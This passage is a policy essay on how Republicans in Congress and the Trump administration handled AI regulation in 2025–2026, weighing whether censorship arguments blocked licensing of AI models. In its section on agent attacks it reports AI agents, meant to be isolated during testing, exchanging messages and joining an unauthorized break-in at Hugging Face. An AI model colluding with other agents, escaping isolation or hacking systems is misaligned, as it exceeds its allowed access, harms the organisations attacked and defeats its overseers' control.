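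The bill poses considerably less risk to speech than the 2023 outline did. It does not mention bias, misinformation or offensive content. Developers would not need permission, so an official could not withhold it because they disliked a chatbot's politics. A determined critic could still object to the secretary's power to demand training data and to the bill's loose definitions. Cruz had objected in 2023 when the FTC took an interest in OpenAI's training data. The bill's definition of "loss of control" includes any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers", which would cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction to keep its answers short.

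Judging from the bill's opening section, Hawley's case for it rests on national security, public safety, competitiveness, civil liberties and jobs. The section covers speech only to the extent that "civil liberties" includes it. Hawley had used censorship as an argument in 2023, when he wanted to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, but he was accusing the companies of silencing people. That view gave him less reason to fear government tests of their products. The bill went no further in 2025, but it returned in September 2026.

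### Trump's order on state laws

The White House had meanwhile returned to state AI laws. According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), a draft order to preempt them leaked on 20 November, and the administration apparently paused it while Congress reconsidered a moratorium. Congress again failed to pass one, and Trump signed the order on 11 December.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump told federal agencies to use the powers they had. His order, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave them these tasks:

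- The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, including any that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" or force companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment.
- Commerce was also to deny states on the list part of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
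- The FTC was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful output.
- The FCC was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.

Trump revived the link between broadband money and state AI laws five months after the Senate removed Cruz's version. He also gave a reason that had played little part in the moratorium debate, writing that states were requiring companies to "embed ideological bias" in models and that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results".

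He gave no example, and there could hardly have been one, because Colorado had postponed the law until June 2026. But the fear has some basis. For example, a bank's software might correctly predict that 10% of applicants from one group and 15% from another will fail to repay a loan, because the second group has lower savings. If the bank refuses everyone above a certain level of risk, it will probably refuse a larger share of the second group. A law that required equal refusal rates could push the bank to understate that group's risk, making its predictions false.

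Colorado's law does not require AI systems to produce false results. It requires reasonable care against "unlawful differential treatment or impact", and Trump left out the word "unlawful" when he quoted it. Under existing civil rights law, a lender can generally defend an accurate measure of risk that it needs for its business, even if the results are unequal, unless another measure would work as well with less unequal results. A fairer system is often also more accurate, because better data on a group that was rare in the system's earlier data will improve its predictions. Many outputs, such as a recommendation to interview somebody, are neither true nor false.

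The best remaining argument for Trump's position is that a company afraid of a lawsuit may equalise its results even when the law doesn't require it, which may make some of its predictions less accurate. That is a reason to write clear defences into discrimination laws, but it does little to support the claim about ideology, since a loan score isn't a political opinion.

The order also gave the FTC a role much like the "speech police" that Cruz had warned against in 2023. To decide which state laws require changes to "truthful outputs", the FTC would have to judge which outputs are truthful.

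The passage on disclosure had more legal support, and it could apply to laws on catastrophic risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they handled content such as hate speech. In September 2025 California passed Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could argue that this is also compelled speech, but its case would be weaker, because explaining how it tests whether its AI will help with weapons is closer to an ordinary safety disclosure than to a statement about contested opinions.

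Trump made some concessions to the Republicans who had defeated the moratorium. He told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. He also wanted it to ensure that "children are protected, censorship is prevented, copyrights are respected, and communities are safeguarded". MeriTalk reported that in 2026 Blackburn praised his call for federal standards, which she contrasted with "AI amnesty", and named almost the same beneficiaries: "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". She apparently counted conservatives among the people whom AI companies might treat unfairly. Blackburn saw political bias as a reason to regulate developers, whereas Cruz had used it to argue for keeping officials away from them.

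## 2026: catastrophic risk returns to the agenda

In 2025 Trump's officials kept the government's tests for weapons and cyberattacks but let AI companies ignore the results. They intervened more directly in 2026. The administration banned Anthropic, the developer of Claude, from the Pentagon in February, and in June it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That summer AI agents, systems that take many actions in a row on their own, attacked other organisations' computers. By September several Republican senators, including Cruz, were working on compulsory rules against catastrophic risk, while Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

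### Controls without a licence

The administration used export controls, which limit who may receive American technology, to force Anthropic to end public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It also asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models only to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls on Anthropic, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June but said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate".

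The export control gave officials the leverage over releases that critics of licensing had warned about. It did not restrict what a chatbot could say about politics, so it was not the kind of censorship that House Republicans had accused Biden's officials of planning. The administration took a product off the market without any law written for AI, whereas Blumenthal and Hawley had at least wanted Congress to create an independent body to make such decisions.

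Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Submission was voluntary, but Lau and colleagues judged that the order went further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry. CISA, whose contacts with social media companies had been a main Republican example of jawboning, would help design the classified tests. By the Republicans' argument, such a request is hard to refuse, and a developer deciding whether to submit a model that summer would have had good reason to consider Anthropic's experience.

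The White House was much less willing to let states act, even when a Republican wrote the bill. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative who had worked at Google, proposed new transparency rules for developers training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest would publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could sue. The bill was mainly about safety and children, and a House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. In June Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, although voters may have preferred him for reasons other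 than the bill.

On 20 March the White House published a framework for federal legislation that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its aims included preventing censorship, protecting children, respecting intellectual property and keeping electricity costs down. AP did not include catastrophic risk when it later listed the framework's aims.

In December 2025, Trump cited Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example of enforced ideology. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, but before a court could test the claim, the governor signed a replacement in May based on giving people notice. The FTC still voted on 1 July to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC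 had no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

### Conservatives who wanted rules

Some conservatives had wanted government to do more about AI since the start of Trump's second term. On 29 January 2025, 33 conservative intellectuals issued a manifesto that criticised American AI development and called for extensive regulation. Steidler wrote in *AI Values Take Center Stage in Senate Hearing, Sen. Cruz Announcement* (Lexington Institute) that they had ignored the race with China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute accused them of seeking "the reshaping of society by unnamed elites" in the name of protecting families.

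Thierer's complaint resembles the Republican one about "woke AI", that a small group is using its control of technology to change the culture. But he directed it at other conservatives, who feared that technology companies were already doing this. A conservative who cares mainly about the family may worry more about a chatbot that befriends a lonely child than about one that gives a left-leaning answer about taxes. That person could distrust both Google and a federal regulator but consider Google the more urgent problem.

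Cruz himself was willing to regulate chatbots for children. In August his Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act, which he had written with the Democrat Brian Schatz. Under the bill, parents would control their children's use of chatbots through family accounts, and companies would have to make the most protective settings the default. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to stop a chatbot from showing minors obscene material or "materially assisting suicide". The committee's release, *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, lists supporters including conservative groups such as the America First Policy Institute and Concerned Women for America, as well as Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

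These are federal rules about what a chatbot may say. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, but it does protect much discussion of suicide, and a cautious company might block more of that discussion than the bill requires. Cruz accepted that risk, as he had with the Take It Down Act.

Cruz was less accommodating to Marsha Blackburn, who had broken with him over state laws in 2025. On 30 September he blocked her bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes of themselves. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relaying a Politico report, described this as the latest round in their long dispute over AI regulation.

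### The agent attacks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September. By the end of that month, reports of AI models hacking into government databases were increasingly common, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

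These events weakened Cruz's claim that the dangers of AI were "all theoretical", and the case for leaving loss of control off Lutnick's list of "demonstrable risks". Agents had attacked Hugging Face, a real company that nobody had told them to attack. The attack was far from a catastrophe and does not prove that a future system would resist being shut down, but it was an actual case that could be examined.

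On 15 September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their 2025 bill to require federal testing. They wrote that the attacks had "removed lingering doubts" about the agents' ability to damage the country's computer systems, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Neither reason involved speech, and the senators had made much the same case a year earlier, when they had to rely more on predictions.

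John Kennedy's position had changed more. In September 2023 he had said that Congress was "not nearly ready" to write a good AI bill. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to be able to shut it down. The company, not the government, would be responsible for shutting the model down. Kennedy was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, because it might put a model beyond effective human control.

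Another Republican, Rand Paul, objected to the bill. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reported that he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul was worried that a loosely worded duty would cover ordinary software. A threshold based on training computation or dangerous abilities could have addressed that concern. He offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead of the bill, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would delay action.

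John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that Congress could put guardrails around "more consequential threats" without harming America's position in the AI race. Cruz said later in the month that he shared the concerns about AI safety. Other Republicans still prioritized competition with China. At a hearing on 30 September, Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the concerns but said the country must not fall behind, and Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly raised competitiveness (MeriTalk).

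It is hard to say how much of this movement the attacks caused. Within a few weeks, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also warned publicly that the companies' products might threaten humanity's existence, heads of large AI companies called for slower development, and AI-related shares fell around the world. Congressional elections were also approaching. Some of the work had started before the attack on Hugging Face, including the most detailed Republican-sponsored bill in the House. The attacks probably did more to help Republicans who already wanted rules than to create new supporters.

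### Four ways to control a model

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. On 23 July they followed it with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. These developers would have to publish information about how they manage risk, submit to independent audits and report incidents. Other Republican sponsors include Erin Houchin of Indiana and Scott Franklin of Florida (LegiScan's *US HB9925*).

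None of the three main duties concerns a chatbot's political answers. The bill's most disputed provision, Section 9(b), would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about risk, third-party audits or incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The ban would cover much of California's 2025 law on catastrophic risk and most of Fiefia's proposal in Utah. States could still protect minors and regulate deployers, the businesses that use AI systems built by others. For example, a state could regulate a bank that used biased lending software. Trump's 2025 order had made the opposite choice, singling out Colorado's law on discrimination as a reason for federal action.

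In the Senate, Thune and Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the talks using accounts from a Senate aide and lobbyists, so the details may have changed. Developers would have a "duty of care" to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company for proof that it was doing so and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model's release, and a ban on state enforcement of laws covering some of the same risks.

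This was closer to licensing than anything Cruz had previously supported, but it differed in a way that is important to the speech argument. Under licensing, an official who dislikes a chatbot's politics could delay the application and ask for more documents without ever stating the real reason. If the government has to act to stop a release, and the company can challenge the decision in court, officials must justify it to a judge. They could still pressure a company privately, but they could not delay a product by doing nothing.

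The plan was also vague in a way that Republicans would normally have attacked. Reuters could not determine what "reasonable" would mean, and the negotiators' idea of preventing harm was broad. A future commerce secretary could argue that false statements about vaccines cause harm and demand proof that a developer was limiting them. A list of covered dangers would prevent this.

Anthropic had included such a list in a draft bill that its representatives were taking to congressional offices in October. CNA, citing Politico, reported that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The steps would be:

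1. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine the company and its most advanced models. The company may pay them, but not according to the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of the listed kind reports it to the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
3. The department can ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model.
4. No other federal agency or officer may suspend its development or use.

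A chatbot's opinion on immigration could not meet this test, however much officials disliked it. The draft comes close to answering the Republican speech objection. It does not rule out informal pressure, but no bill on releases can entirely prevent that. The last step would also have protected Anthropic from a repeat of June, unless Commerce could persuade a judge. The company had an obvious interest in that protection and in the draft's partial override of California's law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

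Hawley preferred to make companies liable for the damage, with prison as a possible penalty. In early October he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Under the bill, a retailer whose agent broke into a rival's server while collecting prices would be liable if the retailer had knowingly run the agent and the agent had recklessly caused the damage. The agent's developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop either company, MeriTalk reported.

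A law like this would avoid most of the speech problem, because it would let a company release any model without asking the government and would punish hacking, which is conduct rather than opinion. But punishment would come only after the harm. A company may be unable to pay for a very large disaster, and the threat of prison deters only executives who believe the disaster could happen.

Hawley told a Senate hearing that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He objected that executives were warning of catastrophe while asking for an exemption from antitrust law, permission to work together and a part in writing the rules. "No to them colluding any further", he said. The same distrust of large companies had led him to the licensing plan in 2023. He still wanted the government to test models before release, and argued for this on national security grounds in the *Washington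 Post* on 29 September.

### A "HOAX" and an accord

Trump dismissed most of this. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and compared it to the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia and to his two impeachments. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would bankrupt them, and said that China would do nothing to hold AI back.

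The question was reasonable. Cruz had argued in 2024 that large companies ask for rules to keep out competitors, and a company that has spent heavily on safety may want others to do the same. But a warning can be true even if the company giving it has a commercial motive. Trump's case was about money and China. He did not respond to the evidence from the agent attacks, and his post did not mention censorship or "woke" chatbots.

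Other Republican leaders were more careful. Vice-President JD Vance expressed caution about regulation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House (AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026)). Johnson told CNN that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race with China, and the House then left for a six-week recess that ran past the election. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told companies that wanted limits to impose their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

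Sacks had a point about pauses, since a company can decide not to release a model it thinks is too dangerous. But it cannot stop its competitors from releasing theirs, which was why several of the executives wanted rules. Some legislators had proposed an antitrust waiver so that companies could agree on safety standards, one of the ideas Hawley had rejected.

On 29 September Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. They agreed that each company was responsible for developing its technology safely and should have internal controls and outside review. According to Roll Call, the White House text stated that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Asked why the executives could be trusted to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding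 people." The same day, he promised never to "stifle" AI (AP, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

The accord had the same basic form as the promises that seven AI companies made to Biden's White House in 2023, which Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee later treated as a route to censorship. The 2023 promises mentioned bias and discrimination, while the reported terms of the 2026 accord covered safety controls and audits, so a Republican could object to the first and accept the second. But the argument about leverage applies to both. If a president with power over export controls asks six companies for promises at the White House, officials can ask for other things in the same meetings, and the public may never hear about them.

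### Cruz's jawboning bill

Cruz was working on a bill against jawboning that would bring such requests into the open. On 16 September the Commerce Committee approved it 18 to 10, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. Its main co-sponsor, Ron Wyden of Oregon, was also a Democrat. Both sides could imagine needing the law, because conservatives remembered the pressure on Facebook over COVID-19 and Democrats complained that Brendan Carr of the FCC was threatening broadcasters. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and the technology industry group NetChoice praised the bill, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict 'jawboning' advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026).

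The bill would let people, broadcasters and online platforms sue agencies or federal employees who used coercion to change or remove speech. The government would also have to keep a public database of its communications with broadcasters, platforms and AI providers. Cruz said the bill would give standing to people whose speech had suffered, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* had lacked. The Constitution requires standing, so Congress cannot entirely remove the requirement, but the database would make it much easier to meet. With it, Jill Hines, a *Murthy* plaintiff whose account Facebook had restricted, could have looked up what officials had asked the company to do and when.

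Maria Cantwell supported a remedy but worried about how the bill would apply to AI. The bill exempts communications made as part of an investigation or enforcement under federal law, but Congress had passed no AI safety law to enforce. She argued that if an Energy Department employee asked a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium, the request could be illegal under the bill and the company might sue the employee.

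Cantwell's example depends on what counts as coercion. An employee who asks a company to look at a list of dangerous answers has not obviously threatened it, but one who adds that the department is also reviewing the company's contracts probably has. Many real cases would fall between these, and a nervous official might not write at all. Cruz disagreed with Cantwell's reading but promised to work with her on how the bill applied to AI. The committee voted 15 to 13 to reject her amendment, which would have removed the bill's provisions on communications with AI providers and on the database.

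A narrow safety law would answer Cantwell's objection to the jawboning bill. If Congress required developers to keep models from helping with nuclear weapons, an official enforcing that law would fall under the bill's exception, so the bill would be safer to pass. The bill would in turn make a safety law safer to pass, because it would give companies a way to fight back if an official used the power to examine models to ask for friendlier political answers.

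Cruz's case for the bill echoed his arguments from 2024. He said it would not let the government remove disfavoured opinions "under the expansive and phony pretense of safety or national security". Officials can misuse both words, but Cruz was then also negotiating the commerce secretary's power over unsafe models, so he evidently did not think every use of "safety" was a pretence.

### Cruz's objection to the Warner bill

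Thirteen days later Cruz had a chance to use the speech argument against a safety bill. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that did not yet have a number. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have had to adopt safety plans, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Warner said the bill was "as pared down as possible".

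Cruz objected, which was enough to stop it. The reasons that Roll Call reported were:

- The bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges".
- Federal standards also had to deal with "the burgeoning patchwork of state laws".
- The United States was in an economic and ideological race with China.
- Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner", and both sides needed to take part.

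None of these arguments is about speech. The "ideological" race comes closest, since Cruz had said in 2025 that the world risked an order built on coercion and surveillance if China won. But that is a reason for American companies to stay ahead, and it would apply even to a law that did not address what chatbots may say. A supporter of the jawboning bill might well argue that Cruz's demand for judges could protect against political misuse of the board. But any business might want the same from a regulator that can delay its products, and Cruz did not connect the demand to speech in the reported remarks.

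Cruz could easily have linked the board to censorship. With open-ended power to write standards, it could in time define a safe model as one that avoids misinformation, and House Republicans had spent 2024 warning about this kind of expansion. Cruz himself had attacked the "phony pretense of safety" less than two weeks before. He now talked mainly about the board's power, the states and China, which suggests that he expected these objections to persuade colleagues, or that they mattered most to him.

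Cruz's procedural complaint has some merit. The bill had not received a hearing, and even a sympathetic senator might want to know how the board would choose its standards. Cruz had objected to Hawley's Section 230 bill in 2023 partly on the same ground. But he now chaired the Commerce Committee and could have called the hearing himself.

The two parties were closer than this exchange suggests. Trump had already asked developers to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before releasing them to partners, and Cruz was discussing audits by the government. They disagreed about whether to compel companies and who would make the final decision. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, argued that companies preparing for some of the largest stock market flotations in history would not put safety ahead of their shareholders. Cruz said he was still working with Thune and Klobuchar on their own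 bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported on 10 September that it might appear as early as the following week.

### After the November elections

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They will hold at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Republicans keep control until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

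Obernolte wanted the House to approve the summer's AI bill before the Democrats took over, and he said negotiators had made significant progress (Vedomosti, a Russian newspaper, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* [Republicans in the US are trying to lock in weak AI regulation], 2026). The bill would also establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Cruz, also a Republican, had fought a similar bill for the centre's predecessor in 2024.

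Obernolte's Democratic partner, Trahan, had less reason to hurry. On 19 November she published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, without the full text. The revision would let states keep laws that protected people better than the federal one, an arrangement called floor preemption. It would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him.

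If the federal law gave developers ten days to report a serious incident, a state that required a report within five days would have to drop its rule under the July bill but could keep it under Trahan's version. A state that allowed twenty days would have to follow the federal deadline under either. The comparison would be harder if a state required fewer audits than the federal law but made companies publish all the results, because lawyers could dispute which law was more protective. Trahan's version also would not resolve Cruz's complaint about the moratorium, since one strict state could still set the rules for the whole country.

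In November, seventeen months after Lutnick took "safety" out of the name of the government's testing centre, members of both parties also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who had already co-written a bill requiring a kill switch. More than two dozen members had joined by the end of the month. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when a system malfunctions or someone compromises it.

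Despite that willingness, legislators had not settled by 4 December whether federal rules should override state ones, and no set of ideas had clear support, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), thought Congress might act on chip exports before January but considered the timing of wider AI laws uncertain under a divided government. Trump could veto any bill the new Congress passed.

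Owen Daniels of CSET suggested to AP that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March framework, which includes preventing censorship. Cruz's jawboning bill already had Democratic votes, so it would be an obvious part of such a bargain. Cruz, who spent much of 2024 arguing that safety rules threatened speech, would then be asking Democrats to protect speech in return for a safety law.

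## Did the censorship argument stop licensing?

The Senate has never voted on a licence for AI models, so any test of whether the censorship argument turned Republicans against one has to be indirect. The claim is that prominent Republicans, by treating AI safety as control of speech, made it politically harder for others in their party to back a licensing bill, and that the bill lost votes it needed as a result. The second part is harder to establish, because many Republicans dislike new federal agencies of any kind and would have opposed a licence even if nobody had mentioned speech. The argument could have changed the outcome only by turning away Republicans who were otherwise open to a licence.

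If the claim is right, four things should follow:

- **Timing:** Republican support for licensing should fall as the argument spreads, mainly from 2024.
- **Stated reasons:** Republicans who reject binding rules should often mention speech.
- **Cosponsors:** Republicans should sign bills about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control more readily than bills that also cover bias or misinformation.
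- **Voters:** Republican voters should be wary of rules described as AI safety, because they are the people who would punish a senator for supporting them.

### Timing and stated reasons

Republican opposition to licensing came before the censorship argument had spread. In September 2023 Cruz opposed licences, citing innovation and China, and directed his complaint about speech at the FTC. House Republicans did not make the full case that Biden's AI policy was censorship until 2024. When the party platform tied AI to free speech that July, the Blumenthal–Hawley outline had been public for ten months without becoming a bill. Republican interest in compulsory rules grew in 2026 while the censorship argument persisted. Cruz was negotiating a duty of care for AI developers in the same month that his committee approved his jawboning bill.

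The censorship argument may already have been at work in 2023. Conservatives had been angry about Facebook and Twitter since 2020, and a senator who shared that anger did not need a staff report to be uneasy about a federal office with power over chatbots. But this unease is hard to distinguish from a general distrust of regulators, which is older. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In it, 67% of the Democrats chose formal government regulation of AI, compared with 38% of the Republicans. Most of the other Republicans wanted looser government oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of giving government more AI expertise. These figures are rough because only about 2% of the legislators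 invited took part, but they show a wide partisan gap before anyone was complaining about "woke" chatbots.

Republicans also rarely cited speech when they opposed binding rules on developers. Rand Paul objected to loose wording in 2026, Joni Ernst and Rick Scott talked about China, and Cruz's reported reasons for blocking Mark Warner's bill did not include speech. Politicians do not always give their real reasons, but the censorship complaint was popular in their party, so a senator moved by it had little reason to hide it.

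Republicans used the speech argument much more against bodies that gave advice or paid for research, such as the National Science Foundation, NIST and the AI Safety Institute, than against licensing. Those bodies had less power than a licensing agency would have had, but they already existed, and Republicans could quote the references to bias and misinformation in their documents.

### Which bills Republicans signed

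The sponsorship record fits the claim better. Four Republican senators backed the 2024 bill for the AI Safety Institute, which left bias and misinformation out of the institute's functions. Republican Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which covers audits, incident reports and risk management, had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring. It would also let the commerce secretary issue an "emergency order" to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Some Republicans will evidently let an official stop a model if the law defines the danger narrowly enough.

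State legislatures provide a closer comparison, because they voted on several AI bills with different emphases. Jacobson and colleagues followed four of them through committee hearings and floor debates:

| Bill | What the debate was about | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, software that assesses defendants before trial | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019 and 2021, AI in hiring | Notice and consent in 2019, race statistics in 2021 | Support from both parties, then a block of Republicans against |
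| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several problems, racial bias among them | Support from both parties |

In Idaho, the bill's Republican sponsor first argued for both fairness and transparency. Opponents answered that bias in the algorithms was speculative, while the existing bail system was visibly unfair. He then stressed that nobody could look inside the "black box", and legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free from bias. The remaining requirement, to open the documents to the public, passed with no votes against.

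Removing bias also made the Idaho bill less demanding, so it may have won votes because it was softer, not because the subject had changed. The two Colorado bills help to separate these explanations. The insurance bill only asked companies to test themselves and report, with no enforcement, and every Republican opposed it. The facial recognition bill, which temporarily stopped police and schools from acquiring the technology, was tougher but still won Republican votes, including from some vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Racial framing seems to have mattered more than severity in Colorado. But the bills also differed in who supported and opposed them. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it, whereas ten insurance associations opposed the insurance bill.

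These debates were about race and equity, not what a chatbot may say, so they support the part of the claim about bias. The 2023 licensing outline did not mention bias, though an opponent could read it into the vague wording.

### Hawley

Josh Hawley is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that anger about censorship turned Republicans against AI oversight. He backed a licensing plan in September 2023, and that December he accused technology companies on the Senate floor of censoring people. If the claim were right, he should have been one of the first to change sides, but he proposed compulsory federal testing in 2025 and was still pressing for it in September 2026.

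He reached the opposite conclusion because he blamed the companies, whereas Cruz, in arguing about AI, worried mainly about officials. The same disputes over Facebook and Twitter can therefore lead a conservative towards regulation or away from it. Marsha Blackburn and Elon Musk, who also complained of political bias in AI, wanted rules too.

Hawley distrusts large companies more than most Republicans do, so his example reveals little about how a colleague with no strong feelings about Google would react to hearing that a new agency will police speech. He also narrowed his own plans and dropped the licence, which could support the claim that the censorship argument stopped licensing. There is no evidence that he dropped it because of speech, though, and his 2025 bill would still have had the Energy Department advise Congress on licensing.

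His record shows that a Republican could believe technology platforms censored conservatives and still support federal control of AI. The censorship argument may still have discouraged some Republicans who were less interested in the subject than he was. Confirming that would require finding a senator who was open to a licence, heard the argument and backed away, and there is no clear public case of this.

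### What Republican voters say

The polling evidence mostly weighs against the claim. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It asked them to choose between mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models and no regulation. The standards were meant to prevent the use of AI to make biological weapons and to stop it from evading human control. Under the no-regulation option, users would be responsible for anything illegal they did. Overall, 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation. The standards had the support of 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats.

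None of these questions used the word "licence". The closest one offered a choice between a formal review like the one for new drugs and a lighter approach, and respondents preferred the review by 68% to 20%. A drug company cannot sell a medicine until the government approves it, so such a review is roughly what Blumenthal and Hawley had in mind.

The institute recruited its respondents through online panels that people choose to join. It gave a margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole sample, which implies about seven points for the roughly 339 Republicans, so small differences between the parties mean little. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported different figures from the same institute for a nearly identical question on formal review, with the Democratic share 12 points higher.

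The Pew Research Center draws its samples at random from home addresses, which makes them more reliable. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, combined two of its surveys, one of 5,023 adults in June 2025 and one of 3,605 adults that March. The main results by party from both organisations are:

| Question | Survey | Republicans | Democrats |
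|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | Anderson and Bishop, March 2025 | 54% | 36% |
| Compulsory standards over no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 77% | 82% |
| Compulsory safety testing before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 72% | 72% |
| Formal review before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 66% | 64% |
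| Formal review before wide release | Miami Herald, 2026 | 64% | 76% |
| Federal national security testing | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 65% | 56% |

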